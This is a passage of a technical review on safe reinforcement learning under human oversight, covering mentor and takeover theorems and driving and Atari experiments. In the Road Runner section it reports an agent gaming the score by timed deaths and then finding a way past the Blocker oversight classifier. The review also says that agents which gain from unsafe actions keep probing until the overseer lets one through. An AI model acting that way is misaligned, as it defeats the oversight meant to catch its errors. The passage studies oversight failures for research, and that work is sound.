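With the backup, amateurs trained the agent about as safely as professionals did without it. The traffic model seems to account for much of the improvement. When Huang and colleagues removed it, violations during training rose from 16.6 to about 39, close to HACO's figure with a professional. They say they ran these variants only once. The theorem can't explain the whole improvement, since it covers neither misses nor learning. Better corrections likely also helped by teaching the agent faster, so that it proposed fewer unsafe actions and the overseer had fewer to miss.

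The system chose the professionals' actions over those of the backup traffic model in about 60 to 70 per cent of cases throughout training. For amateurs, the share started at a similar level and fell almost to zero by around step 25,000, so by then the traffic model was making nearly all the corrections. Huang and colleagues suggest that the amateurs were tired or inconsistent. The estimates might also have become less favourable to human actions in the states where late takeovers happened, and the selection data can't separate the two explanations. The experiment varied the overseer's experience rather than introducing errors at a known rate, so it doesn't show how bad human feedback could get before the method fails.

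### Agents that ask a mentor for help

In a separate line of theory, the agent decides when to hand over control to a person, called a mentor or advisor, who answers when asked. The person no longer has to watch for danger but does have to answer safely.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) considers environments with traps, mistakes that permanently reduce what the agent can achieve. An agent that has to try everything will fall into traps, so ordinary guarantees for learning agents exclude them or assume that the environment resets. Kosoy's agent can instead delegate an action to an advisor and watch what the advisor does.

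In every state, the advisor must never take an action that loses value in the long run, and must have at least some fixed, positive probability of taking an optimal action. The advisor may otherwise be slow and inefficient. If the numbers of states, actions and hypotheses about the environment are also finite, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible behaviour shrinks towards zero as its planning horizon grows. The agent delegates to the advisor only occasionally.

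This requirement is much weaker than expertise for harmless mistakes, but for irreversible ones it amounts to ε = 0. The agent can treat any action it has seen the advisor take as safe in that state, which is how it learns to avoid traps without testing them. It can therefore also repeat an advisor's lapse many times. If an advisor takes a shortcut that has a 1 per cent chance of disaster and comes to no harm, an agent that then takes the shortcut 200 times has only about a 13 per cent chance of avoiding disaster. Under HACO's bound, by contrast, a human error counts once, on the step where the human makes it.

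Kosoy's earlier essay *Catastrophe Mitigation Using DRL* (2017) relaxes the first condition for situations in which a catastrophe already threatens. In these situations, the advisor can lose long-run value at a limited rate, because even a sensible person may be unable to remove the threat. The guarantee weakens as that rate rises and as the best policy takes longer to reach safety.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) does not require the mentor to be safe. Its idealized agent keeps a set of the most credible models of the world and chooses the policy with the best expected reward under the worst model in the set. A larger set makes the agent more pessimistic. If something has never happened before, some model in a large enough set predicts that it would be disastrous, and the agent avoids causing it because no experience contradicts that model.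 When pessimism leaves the agent without a promising course of action, it can defer to the mentor.

They prove that, for any positive δ the designers choose, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with probability at least 1 − δ, cause no unprecedented event of the kind in question. They also prove that the agent's performance eventually reaches at least the mentor's, while the chance that it defers to the mentor falls to zero. Both results assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth. The mentor may act badly, but the protection covers only events that have not yet occurred. If the mentor causes a new kind of accident, that accident now has a precedent, so the theorem no longer rules out the agent repeating it. The agent may still avoid it because of the low reward that followed.

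Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, put numbers on survival. In their setting, μ(s,a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in one round when the agent takes action a in situation s. The chance of surviving T rounds is the product

μ(s₁,a₁) × μ(s₂,a₂) × … × μ(s_T,a_T)

The agent aims to ask few questions and still come close to the product the mentor would have achieved. When asked, the mentor reveals the action their policy prescribes for the current situation. The guarantee assumes that this policy is fixed, so the same situation always gets the same answer, and that it belongs to a class of policies simple enough to learn from examples. It also assumes that answers carry over to similar situations, meaning that if the agent uses the mentor's action from a nearby situation, the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls at most in proportion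 to the distance between the two.

The agent acts alone when it has a relevant answer from a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. As the number of rounds T grows, the gap between its performance and the mentor's approaches zero, and so does the fraction of rounds on which it asks. Plaut, Zhu and Russell also show that without the simplicity condition, any algorithm must either keep asking at a constant rate or be nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

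The mentor doesn't have to be perfect here, but an agent that matches the mentor is no safer than the mentor. If the mentor's policy carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe in each round, the chance of avoiding catastrophe over 10,000 rounds is about 37 per cent. This holds however many questions the agent asks, because it applies the mentor's policy even when it doesn't ask. The theorem doesn't cover random slips, because a mentor who usually brakes at a junction but occasionally lets the car continue isn't following a fixed policy.

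*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), by Plaut and colleagues, extends the approach from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward in environments where actions have lasting effects. It still relies on a mentor and on transferring knowledge between similar situations, and again both the average shortfall and the rate of asking approach zero over time. In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) remove the mentor and instead let the agent abstain from risky decisions without penalty. This replaces the assumption about a person with the assumption that doing nothing is always safe, which may hold for a program that can decline a task but does not hold for a car in the fast lane.

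All the mentor theorems assume the mentor answers immediately. At ten steps a second, a driving agent would need an answer within a tenth of a second or have to ask well before the danger. The mentor also has to understand a situation they may not have been watching. These theorems don't require κ as an assumption about human vigilance, but they do require the agent to recognize when it doesn't know what to do and the mentor to answer well at short notice.

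### Limiting the risk of a robot that asks

*Risk-Controlled Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Liu, Haghbayan and colleagues, 2026) applies the ask-for-help arrangement to robot arms. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The model in this paper also looks up recorded expert demonstrations that resemble the current scene. The paper's system, R2-VLA, adds a program that predicts how far the robot's intended movement is from what an expert would do. If the prediction exceeds a threshold λ, the robot asks the expert and carries out the expert's action.

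Their first theorem starts from a comparison of two copies of the same task. The expert controls one throughout, and R2-VLA controls the other. Let R_E be the expert's chance of failing the task alone, and R(λ) the chance that R2-VLA fails. If the two copies stay identical to the end, they have the same outcome, so R2-VLA can fail only if the expert fails as well or the copies separate at some point:

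R(λ) ≤ R_E + Pr(the copies ever separate)

The two copies can't separate on a step where the robot asks, because the expert then chooses the action in both. On a step where the robot acts alone, Liu and colleagues assume that the chance of separating is at most a constant times the distance between the robot's action and the expert's. Adding these chances over the autonomous steps gives an upper limit on the overall chance of separating, which depends on how uncertain the robot was when it acted alone and how accurately it predicted its uncertainty.

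The theorem assumes less about the expert than HACO does. R_E is the expert's failure rate from ordinary starting positions. It does not cover rescues from positions the robot's own actions led to, because the bound already counts every separation as a failure. An ordinary record of expert performance is therefore the right measure of R_E, though not of ε, as long as the expert acts the same way when asked as when in control.

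The bound is loose because it counts every separation, even a harmless one such as setting a bowl down a centimetre to the left. With 40 autonomous steps and a 2 per cent chance of separating on each, the bound adds 0.8 to the expert's failure rate, however few of those separations would spoil the task. It would also be correct to count only harmful separations, after which the robot fails at a task the expert would have completed, but the distance between two actions doesn't show which separations are harmful. The assumption about distance has another problem in a simulator without randomness. Two slightly different actions there are generally certain to lead to different states, so the chance of separating doesn't shrink as the actions get closer.

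R2-VLA's practical guarantee comes from calibration. Liu and colleagues run the whole system, including the expert, on a set of held-out tasks at each candidate threshold and count the failures. They keep the thresholds at which a statistical test supports a failure rate below the target, and choose the one at which the robot asks the expert for help least often. They calibrate again on fresh tasks after adding the expert's corrections to the store of demonstrations, because the additions change the robot's behaviour.

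This procedure doesn't require a good expert, because the failure count includes the expert's errors, and if they are too frequent, no threshold should pass. But it assumes the expert is as reliable in use as during calibration. If the expert were rested during calibration and tired a month later, the guarantee would no longer hold, and nothing in the procedure would reveal this.

In simulated tests with three robot models and four groups of tasks, R2-VLA reached its target success rate in 11 of 12 combinations. In the other, it reached 78.9 per cent against a target of 80. The expert was a separately trained policy, so the tests don't cover human delay or fatigue. For one of the models, average success rose from 62.8 per cent without help to 72.0 per cent when the robot asked for help at 49 per cent of decisions. Asking equally often but at random gave 65.5 per cent, and in one group of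 tasks it did slightly worse than no help. The timing of the requests evidently matters as well as the quality of the answers. In the group with the longest tasks, the robot using that model asked for help at two-thirds of decisions and still failed 57 per cent of the time, just within the target failure rate of at most 60 per cent.

The table sets out what each result requires and what an overseer's error does to it.

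| Result | Assumed of the overseer | Guarantee | Effect of overseer error |
|---|---|---|---|
| TS2C (Xue and colleagues) | No minimum skill, but accurate value estimates | Failures at most the teacher's own, plus an allowance | The teacher's failures stay in the bound, and estimation errors widen it |
| PE-RLHF (Huang and colleagues) | Takes over when needed, but may then act badly | After a takeover, expected reward at least the traffic model's, if values are exact | The model can replace bad actions, but nothing covers missed takeovers |
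| Delegative learning (Kosoy) | Never loses long-run value, and sometimes acts optimally | Shortfall from the best policy vanishes with few delegations | One irreversible error voids the guarantee |
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | No safety requirement | Agent very probably causes no unprecedented event, and eventually matches the mentor | Accidents the mentor has caused lose their protection |
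| Asking for help (Plaut, Zhu and Russell) | Fixed, learnable policy whose answers suit similar situations | Survival chance close to the mentor's with few questions | The agent inherits errors in the policy, and random slips are not covered |
| R2-VLA theorem (Liu and colleagues) | Acts the same when asked as when in control | Task risk at most the expert's plus the chance of any divergence | The expert's own risk stays in the bound |
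| R2-VLA calibration (Liu and colleagues) | As reliable in use as during calibration | Failure rate below a chosen target, with high confidence | Calibration counts existing errors but misses later decline |

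## Simulator experiments on failures during supervised training

The theorems use the overseer's two error rates to calculate a limit on failures. In experiments, researchers can do the reverse by counting the failures that happen while an overseer is on duty and inferring the error rates from them. Nearly all the counts come from video games and driving simulators, where a crash hurts nobody.

### Atari games with a human overseer, then a classifier

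Losing lives while learning an Atari game does no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues had to choose which events to treat as catastrophic. In Pong, the agent's paddle must not go near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, where a coyote chases the player's bird, the agent must not lose a life on the first level.

After about four hours, a classifier called the Blocker replaced the human and oversaw the agent for another 12 to 24 hours at normal game speed. Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001.

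The two perfect scores are evidence only about how well the human noticed danger, because the actions the Blocker substituted were safe by design. In Pong it always substituted a move upwards, and in Space Invaders it removed the shot from whatever the agent was about to do, so ε was practically zero. The human's session in Pong contained about 120 attempted catastrophes, roughly one every two minutes. A person who misses one attempt in 50 would still catch all 120 about one time in 11, so a perfect session of this length doesn't rule out a miss probability that would be alarming in a car.

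The Pong Blocker also stopped every attempt by other agents, including one that Saunders and colleagues had trained to seek out the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder because an agent can score more by dying at the right time and repeating part of the first level than by playing the unfamiliar second level. An early version of the Blocker prevented the usual form of this trick, and deaths were rare at first. After 16 million frames, however, the agent found another form, in which it ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. The Blocker failed to stop this, presumably because the position looked unlike its training examples, and the death rate rose almost to that of an agent with no oversight.

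The conditional miss probability, m, therefore depends on the agent as well as the overseer. An agent that gains from an unsafe action will keep exploring until it finds a version the overseer lets through, and will then repeat it. A test on only the first few million frames would have made this Blocker look very reliable.

The human's labeling mistakes were partly responsible for the failures. When Saunders and colleagues corrected the labels and retrained the Blocker, the average death rate fell from 0.002 per frame to 0.0001. They don't report how many labels were wrong, or how many of the errors were missed catastrophes rather than false alarms, so the human miss rate in Road Runner is unknown. Even at the lower death rate, there would be about 1,600 deaths in 16 million frames.

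They also tested whether the overseer could leave once the agent had learned to avoid catastrophes. After a period in which a human blocked catastrophes, some agents continued with a penalty for each catastrophe but no one to prevent it. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than anything the agent could gain in an episode. The catastrophes became less frequent but never stopped.

Saunders and colleagues attributed the agent's continued attempts at catastrophes in Pong to forgetting. An agent that had mastered the game still attempted a catastrophe about once in 100,000 frames, or once in 100 episodes. The attempts stopped only when the researchers turned off learning and made the agent always choose its top-rated action. With learning on, the probability the agent assigned to a catastrophic action fluctuated between one in a billion and 0.3, even long after it had mastered the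 game. The unsafe-proposal rate, p, had fallen from about 1 in 166 during the human's session, but it could jump back up without warning while training continued.

### How much human time the method needs

Saunders and colleagues estimate the human's hours with a simple formula:

C = t × ρ × N

C is the total time, t is the time the human spends on each observation, ρ is the number of observations per attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempts the Blocker needs as examples. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, so C was about 4.4 hours.

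The weak point is ρ, which rose to about 100,000 once the Pong agent had learned to avoid the forbidden zone. If the agent had been that careful from the start, the human would have needed 110 days of continuous watching to collect the same 120 examples. The Blocker takes more human time to train when the agent is safer, because the human waits longer for each example.

For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall from, Saunders and colleagues assume that an agent needs 100 million frames to reach every room with a ledge. They estimate that this would require a year or more of human supervision. At Pong's pace of 0.8 seconds per frame, it would take two and a half years.

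The researchers had already encountered a milder form of the problem in Space Invaders. After the human blocked shots at the left-hand barrier, the agent stayed to the left of it and seldom reached the other two. Collecting examples at all three would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so they started some episodes with the agent under the middle or right-hand barrier. This is easy in a game, but a team training a real car would have to stage the dangerous situations.

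### Making the expert worse on purpose

The most direct way to study ε is to vary the expert's quality and count the failures. Peng and colleagues did this with EGPO's guardian program. The usual expert reached its destination in 86 per cent of test drives, and they replaced it with two earlier snapshots of an expert in training, which succeeded in 60 and 30 per cent. Agents trained under better experts had fewer collisions during training and drove better, which Peng and colleagues take as empirical support for their theorem.

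The direction of the effect is clear, but the results appear only as curves, without totals, so it is hard to tell whether failures rise in proportion to ε, as the theorem's limit does. The success rate is also a rough proxy for ε, because an expert can fail to arrive without hitting anything.

Because EGPO's switch relies on the expert's own policy, a worse expert also lets more unsafe actions through. Peng and colleagues suggest that immature experts intervene chaotically and confuse the agent, which would then propose more unsafe actions. The extra collisions could therefore come from the expert's actions after a takeover (ε), the switch (κ) or the agent's proposals (p). To isolate ε, researchers would have to keep a good switch and give the weak expert control only after the switch had triggered. The same three explanations could apply to the earlier comparison of amateur and professional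 overseers under HACO.

An imperfect expert did not prevent safe training. The usual expert averaged 1.26 collisions per test drive, while collisions during supervised training fell to almost zero per episode. The trained agent, driving without the guardian, averaged 0.56. This is consistent with the theorem, which sets only an upper limit.

Peng and colleagues ran a small trial on a single map with a human guardian. Total training cost, which counts collisions, was 6.14 over 15,000 steps, or about 0.4 collisions per 1,000 steps. An unsupervised agent with a built-in limit on collisions needed 185,000 steps to reach a similar success rate, and its total cost was 452.5, or about 2.4 collisions per 1,000 steps.

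### HACO's thirty violations

HACO's main experiment used a larger set of training scenes. Li and colleagues count each collision with another vehicle or an obstacle as a safety violation. The earlier figure of about 30 violations per 30,000-step run was an average of 30.14 (standard deviation 11.36).

The best-performing unsupervised agent learned from a reward that penalised collisions. Its success rate in later tests was 82 per cent, against 83 per cent for HACO, but it had about 2,768 violations in training, 92 times as many as HACO. Most of that gap comes from its longer training, which took a million steps, 33 times as many as HACO's. Per 1,000 steps, it had 2.8 violations and HACO had 1.0.

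The total number of accidents is the right measure for someone who wants to train a driver with as few accidents as possible. The rate per step is more relevant for judging the overseer, although the ratio of 2.8 to 1 probably understates the overseer's contribution. The unsupervised rate is an average over a million steps, and the agent had already learned a good deal before many of them. The rate over its first 30,000 steps would be a fairer comparison and was presumably much higher.

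HACO's average is the basis for the earlier estimate that ε + κ was at least about 0.001. One standard deviation either way gives 0.0006 to 0.0014. On the same assumption, that each violation was one unsafe step, the total divides into misses, which can occur at any training step, and errors in the human's 8,316 steps of driving:

30,000 × (average miss rate) + 8,316 × (average action error rate) = 30.14

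This is one equation with two unknowns, and very different overseers satisfy it.

| Share of violations due to misses | Misses per 1,000 training steps | Human errors per 1,000 steps of human driving |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1.0 | 0 |
| Half | 0.5 | 1.8 |
| None | 0 | 3.6 |

Li and colleagues do not report who was driving when each violation occurred, so their results cannot separate ε from κ. Matching the takeover record to the simulator's collision record would give a first answer, although a crash after a late takeover would still count as the human's error. The rates in the table are also averages over the states the car visited, so the theorem's worst-case rates must be at least as high.

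Li and colleagues ran two older methods for comparison. In HG-DAgger (human-gated dataset aggregation), a human takes over as in HACO, and the agent learns by imitating the human. IWR (intervention weighted regression) also relies on imitation but gives extra weight to the human's corrections. HG-DAgger had 38.35 violations and IWR had 77.38, each in 50,000 steps. However, the human drove for 30,000 of those steps to provide warm-up demonstrations, so the agent drove under supervision for only 20,000.

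Li and colleagues don't state which steps the totals cover. If all the violations occurred in the supervised part, the rates were 1.9 per 1,000 steps for HG-DAgger and 3.9 for IWR. If the totals cover all 50,000 steps, the rates were 0.8 and 1.5, which would put HG-DAgger below HACO. Li and colleagues also report running each of these methods only once, yet neither total is a whole number, so the figures must have been averaged or adjusted in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

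A human could intervene in the same way under all three methods, so if the differences in violation counts are real, they probably reflect how fast each agent stopped proposing unsafe actions more than how well the human watched.

### An expert who may fail only once

Huang and colleagues allowed the human overseer in the HAIM-DRL experiments no more than one failure. The overseer had seven years of driving experience and licences from the United States and China. Over three runs of 30,000 steps, training still produced an average of 29.84 violations, while the human drove for 7,759 steps.

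These figures might allow separate estimates of the two error rates. If the rule applied to each run and covered every collision under human control, the human caused at most one of the roughly 30 violations while driving, and the rest came from failing to take over in time. The action error rate would then be no more than about 0.13 per 1,000 steps of human driving, and the miss rate would be about 0.96 per 1,000 training steps.

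Huang and colleagues do not explain how they enforced the rule, or whether a crash just after a late takeover counted against the expert. They may have discarded runs with a second failure, which would make the reported runs a favourable selection. The rule may also have applied only to the hour of demonstrations recorded beforehand, when the same kind of driving produced 0.03 violations per episode. The calculation is suggestive, but it depends on how one sentence is read.

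HAIM-DRL adds a penalty for disturbing the traffic behind the car, but the penalty made no visible difference to safety in training. When Huang and colleagues ran HACO themselves, they recorded an average of 30.05 violations, almost the same as for their own method. Individual runs varied by about ten violations, so three runs of each method could not have revealed a modest improvement. Because of this variation, the near-exact match with the 30.14 violations that HACO's developers reported is partly luck and doesn't show that the rate is known precisely.

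Their single runs of the older methods gave 35.58 violations for HG-DAgger and 69.74 for IWR. IWR again did much worse, but in a later experiment it did better than HG-DAgger.

### A comparison with human driving alone

That experiment comes from *From Learning to Mastery*, by a different group of Li and colleagues in Tianjin. They trained agents for 50,000 steps in the same simulator, MetaDrive. HG-DAgger had 56.13 violations, IWR had 48.78, and PVP (Proxy Value Propagation) had 33.67. Their method, H-DSAC, which builds on PVP, had 32.12.

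They also report that a human driving alone crashed 23 times in 50,000 steps, which gives a rough reference point for ε. The table lists this count beside those from supervised training.

| Who drove | Total steps | Steps driven by the human | Violations | Violations per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HACO agent and human | 30,000 | 8,316 | 30.14 | 1.00 |
| HACO agent and human, repeated for HAIM-DRL | 30,000 | 8,369 | 30.05 | 1.00 |
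| HAIM-DRL agent and human | 30,000 | 7,759 | 29.84 | 0.99 |
| PVP agent and human | 50,000 | 15,700 | 33.67 | 0.67 |
| H-DSAC agent and human | 50,000 | 14,800 | 32.12 | 0.64 |
| Human alone, Tianjin | 50,000 | 50,000 | 23 | 0.46 |

With H-DSAC, an AI learner and its human overseer together crashed only about 40 per cent more often than a person driving alone. If the human also crashed at the solo rate of 0.46 per 1,000 steps after taking over, the human would account for about 7 of H-DSAC's 32 violations. The other 25 would be misses by the overseer, or about 0.5 per 1,000 training steps.

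At the same solo rate, HACO's 8,316 human steps would produce about 4 of the 30 violations. To produce all 30, the human would have to crash nearly eight times as often after a takeover as in ordinary driving. This is possible, because takeovers begin in bad positions and the two experiments used different people and scenes. Still, given this comparison and HAIM-DRL's rule, missed or late takeovers are more likely to be the main source of harm.

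The solo figure is also a reason not to apply any of these rates to real roads. At ten steps a second, 23 crashes in 50,000 steps is about one every three and a half minutes, far more than any ordinary driver has. The simulated roads are full of cones and broken-down vehicles, and the driver sees them on a screen and is in no danger from hitting them. On the other hand, according to Huang and colleagues, the simulator limits cars steered with the wheel to 40 kilometres an hour, which gives an overseer more time to react than on a motorway.

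### Short sessions with plenty to do

The overseers in the driving experiments worked under conditions that make it easier to pay attention. Each HACO experiment had one participant, who took part for about 50 minutes and then had to rest for at least three hours. HAIM-DRL used a single driver for the whole project, in sessions of about 65 minutes. Three runs with one person can show variation between runs, but not between overseers. The Atari sessions were longer, but two of the researchers watched them themselves, at a speed they had chosen.

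The overseers also had to intervene often. With HAIM-DRL, they were still driving about a fifth of the time after 20,000 steps, when the agent already completed most of its test drives. A person who takes over this often has little chance to stop paying attention and knows that the agent will soon make another mistake.

Training ended at about the point where the overseer's job would have become dull. None of these experiments had a person watch the agent through a long stretch with few errors, so they could not have shown whether m rises when an agent errs only once a day. Their miss rates are for an alert person watching an agent that made frequent mistakes, which is a different job from overseeing a nearly finished system.

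### A real car on a university campus

Li and colleagues in Tianjin went on to train a real vehicle on campus roads, among pedestrians, cyclists and other cars. A human driver could take control with a switch, the steering wheel or the pedals. Training lasted 100,000 steps at ten steps a second, which is about 2.8 hours, though the team describes it as about two.

In the first 10,000 steps the car behaved almost at random and the driver took over constantly. Takeovers then declined until about step 50,000, when the team added more traffic and pedestrians and the rate briefly shot up again. By step 80,000 the car could complete the route without help.

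The researchers conclude that the method learns with low safety costs in the real world. For the real car, however, they report only the takeover rate, not the number of collisions or near misses. At the simulator's collision rate, 100,000 steps would have produced about 64 collisions. A campus trial could hardly have continued after even a few, so the driver was almost certainly far more reliable than the simulator's overseers, or had an easier task. The driver was in the moving car and so had good reason to take over early. The team also trained the car on a single route, while the simulated agents faced 20 different scenes.

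The takeover rate cannot replace the missing count, because it falls both when the agent improves and when the driver grows more trusting and lets more mistakes pass. This car did improve, since it later drove both the training route and an unfamiliar one. But the rate would have fallen in much the same way if the driver had also begun to miss mistakes.

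## What late, missed and wrong interventions teach the agent

An overseer's error can cause an immediate collision. It also enters the stored data from which the agent learns, where it can cause further harm. A late takeover can mark the wrong action as the mistake, and a bad correction becomes an example for the agent to copy. When the overseer misses a danger and no accident follows, the record looks the same as a record of safe driving.

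### Late takeovers and misplaced blame

Suppose a learning car holds its speed towards a stopped lorry for half a second and then brakes hard. The overseer has also seen the danger and presses the takeover paddle just as the car starts to brake. If the program penalizes whatever the agent was doing at the moment of takeover, it penalizes the braking, which was correct, instead of the mistake of holding speed five steps earlier.

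Li and colleagues found that such delays were usual, and HACO's takeover cost allows for them with this formula:

cost = 1 − (a_n · a_h) / (|a_n| × |a_h|)

a_n is the agent's action and a_h is the human's, each written as a list of numbers such as steering and acceleration. The fraction is the cosine of the angle between them. It equals 1 if they point the same way and −1 if they point in opposite directions, so the cost ranges from 0 to 2. If the human steers 0.2 and brakes at −0.8, the cost is about 0.04 for an agent that was already steering 0.3 and braking at −0.5, and about 1.97 for one that was still accelerating straight ahead at 0.5.

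The formula compares only the direction of the agent's and human's actions. If neither is steering, an agent that brakes at −0.05 when the human brakes at −0.8 incurs no takeover cost, even though its braking was far too weak. The formula also doesn't identify the original fault. HACO does pass takeover costs back to earlier actions, and at a discount factor of 0.99 an action five steps earlier receives about 95 per cent of the cost. But if the agent has begun to brake by the time of the takeover, the cost is only 0.04, so the earlier fault also goes almost unpenalised.

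Li and colleagues tested the design by changing one part at a time and letting the trained agent drive alone.

| Version of HACO | Average return | Violations per test drive | Test drives completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 349 | 0.79 | 83% |
| Rarer, longer takeovers | 220 | 0.87 | 39.7% |
| Constant penalty for every takeover | 23 | 0.42 | 0% |
| No penalty for takeovers | 85 | 1.07 | 0% |

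Li and colleagues report that the agent trained with a constant penalty never left its starting point, though its average return of 23 suggests it moved a little. It also had the fewest violations of the four, so a comparison on safety alone would have ranked it first. They attribute the failure to badly timed takeovers, which leave the agent unable to tell good driving from bad. That is plausible, but the constant penalty also punished takeovers more in general, and staying parked is one way to avoid them. They ran each altered version only once, which is too few runs to separate the two explanations.

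When the human overseer took over less often and drove for longer each time, the agent's success rate fell by half. HACO penalizes the agent only at the first step of a takeover, so fewer takeovers gave it fewer penalties to learn from. An overseer who drives well but steps in too late, or keeps the wheel after the danger has passed, may therefore train a worse agent.

An agent's action at the moment of takeover may be no worse than its other actions. In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight people supervised a simulated robot on three manipulation tasks, over about 200,000 recorded steps. The ratio of the value of the robot's action to that of the best available action was nearly the same whether or not the person took over. Takeovers differed in that the robot had made little progress, or had lost ground, over the preceding steps. In that setting, penalizing only the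 action at takeover is close to penalizing an arbitrary action. People overseeing cars presumably react more to approaching danger than to stalled progress, so the finding may apply only partly to driving.

Delay also harms agents that learn purely by imitation, for a different reason. If the overseer always takes over just before the car hits the kerb, the agent sees many examples of escaping the kerb and none of staying in the lane. Zhu, Meger and Dudek (2026) measured the effect of delay in *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, using a simulated humanoid body and a program as the expert. They trained agents with HG-DAgger on equal-sized data sets that differed in how late the expert took over. The average reward fell from 4,165 with short delays to 3,714 with average delays and 3,343 with long ones, and the termination rate was about three times as high with long delays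 as with short.

### Finding the fault behind a late takeover

Spencer and colleagues proposed an early remedy, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), in 2020. As Zhu and colleagues describe it, EIL labels the states just before a takeover as bad and the states without a takeover as good. It trains a cost function on these labels, and the agent then learns to imitate the expert and avoid high-cost states.

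It is hard to decide how many steps before a takeover to label as bad. If the window is short and the overseer is late, the mistake falls outside it and counts as good driving, but a long window includes many actions that were fine. Zhu and colleagues tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. The agent did badly when they labelled all 30 steps as bad, and also when they labelled everything outside the bad window as good. In their final version, they labelled only states more than 30 steps before a takeover as good.

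Their own method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), asks the expert for one more piece of information, which is how late the takeover was. The expert picks one of four grades:

1. The agent has made a minor mistake, such as a slight deviation.
2. The agent has made a mistake that will lead to a crash within ten steps, or has slowed down a great deal or missed a clear opportunity.
3. Only an immediate takeover can prevent a crash.
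4. The agent has crashed, or the expert has taken over too late to prevent it.

LfDI assumes that errors add up in the expert's judgement and that the expert takes over once the recent total passes a threshold. A distracted or trusting expert has a higher threshold, which LfDI represents with a higher grade. Suppose stretch A of a drive ended in a takeover at grade 3, while stretch B passed without one at grade 2. The error total in A must have exceeded the higher threshold, while the total in B stayed below the lower one, so A was worse. If A had ended in a takeover at grade 1 and B had passed without one at grade 3, neither stretch could be shown to be worse, so LfDI would not compare them.

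A network then learns a cost for each action, such that the stretches judged worse have higher totals. In the model, the probability that A is worse than B is

e^c(A) / (e^c(A) + e^c(B))

where c(A) and c(B) are the summed costs. No single comparison identifies the faulty action. Over many comparisons, though, actions that keep appearing before takeovers and seldom elsewhere accumulate a high cost, while harmless actions that happened to be nearby do not. To keep the costs realistic, Zhu and colleagues also add random noise to the expert's actions and train the network to output the size of the noise. Without this step, 99 per cent of highway drives ended in failure.

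LfDI was tested with human experts in three simple traffic simulations. The table shows the share of drives that ended in a collision, off the road or on the wrong side of it.

| Task | HG-DAgger | EIL | LfDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 85% | 100% | 34% |
| Roundabout | 36% | 30% | 24% |
| Intersection | 45% | 44% | 40% |

On the highway, LfDI's agent also travelled almost twice as far as HG-DAgger's. EIL's agent drove fastest and always failed. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the late takeovers, which make dangerous states look acceptable. But at the roundabout, EIL had fewer failures than HG-DAgger, so delay doesn't always make its labels useless. The differences at the intersection were small.

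LfDI's highway result depended partly on training data from drives with no expert at all, in which every crash automatically received grade 4. Without these drives, the failure rate rose from 34 to 50 per cent. A team with a real car could not collect such data safely. The method also relies on honest and fairly accurate grades. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the experts' own grades with the intended level of delay, the failure rate rose to 58 per cent, though this was still well below HG-DAgger's.

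Ren and colleagues edit the takeover records from production cars so that the correction comes earlier, without asking the driver anything. To create a training target for a moment two seconds before the driver braked, their program copies the path the car followed from the takeover onwards and moves its starting point back to where the car was at that moment. It makes five copies, shifted back by 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds. If a copy's initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 metres per second, or its heading by more than 30 degrees, the program replaces it with a slightly altered version of the recorded path.

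An earlier correction isn't always a better one. In two of the four cases that Ren and colleagues illustrate, some shifted paths leave the drivable area. A second network therefore scores the shifted paths along with 128 alternatives, which are the driving model's own plans and random variations on them. The best candidate replaces the recorded path only within the six seconds before a takeover, and only if it scores more than 0.1 higher. About a third of the targets in that window change. When Ren and colleagues relaxed these limits, 78 per cent changed and the trained model did slightly worse.

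The test covered 587 difficult situations reconstructed from other takeover records. The deployed model handled 70.9 per cent of them successfully. Training it to imitate the recorded drives raised this to 75.3 per cent, and training it on the edited targets raised it to 81.6 per cent. In situations where another vehicle cut in, the deployed model succeeded 86.9 per cent of the time. Imitation lowered this slightly to 84.9 per cent, while the edited targets raised it to 92.7 per cent.

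The success rate was 75.3 per cent with a single shift of half a second, 75.9 with three shifts and 81.5 with all five. Most of the gain came from adding shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds, which suggests that many useful corrections should have begun well before the driver acted. The size of the gain is less certain, because Ren and colleagues compared their settings on the same situations that they used for the main result. The other vehicles in these tests also follow their recorded paths and don't react to the car.

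### Wrong corrections

When the overseer takes over in time but acts badly, an agent that learns from the correction learns the bad action. HACO's update favours the human's action even when the agent's was better. The agent can also learn to repeat an unsafe action that happened to cause no harm at the time.

People may also perform worse when correcting an agent than they ordinarily do. By Teegavarapu and colleagues' measure, human corrections were further from the best available action than human demonstrations of the whole task. This fits the earlier concern that a record of ordinary driving understates ε after a takeover. The measure is somewhat unfair to people, however, because it takes its values from one trained policy. Several of the tasks have more than one good solution, so a person who grasps an object from the left can score badly if the policy grasps it from the right.

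Even correct interventions can teach the wrong general lesson. Human overseers usually slow the car down to get it out of trouble, and Li and colleagues report that HACO's agents therefore tend to drive slowly and give way too often at junctions. Each correction was appropriate where it occurred, but an agent that sees human driving mostly in emergencies learns to drive the same way in ordinary conditions.

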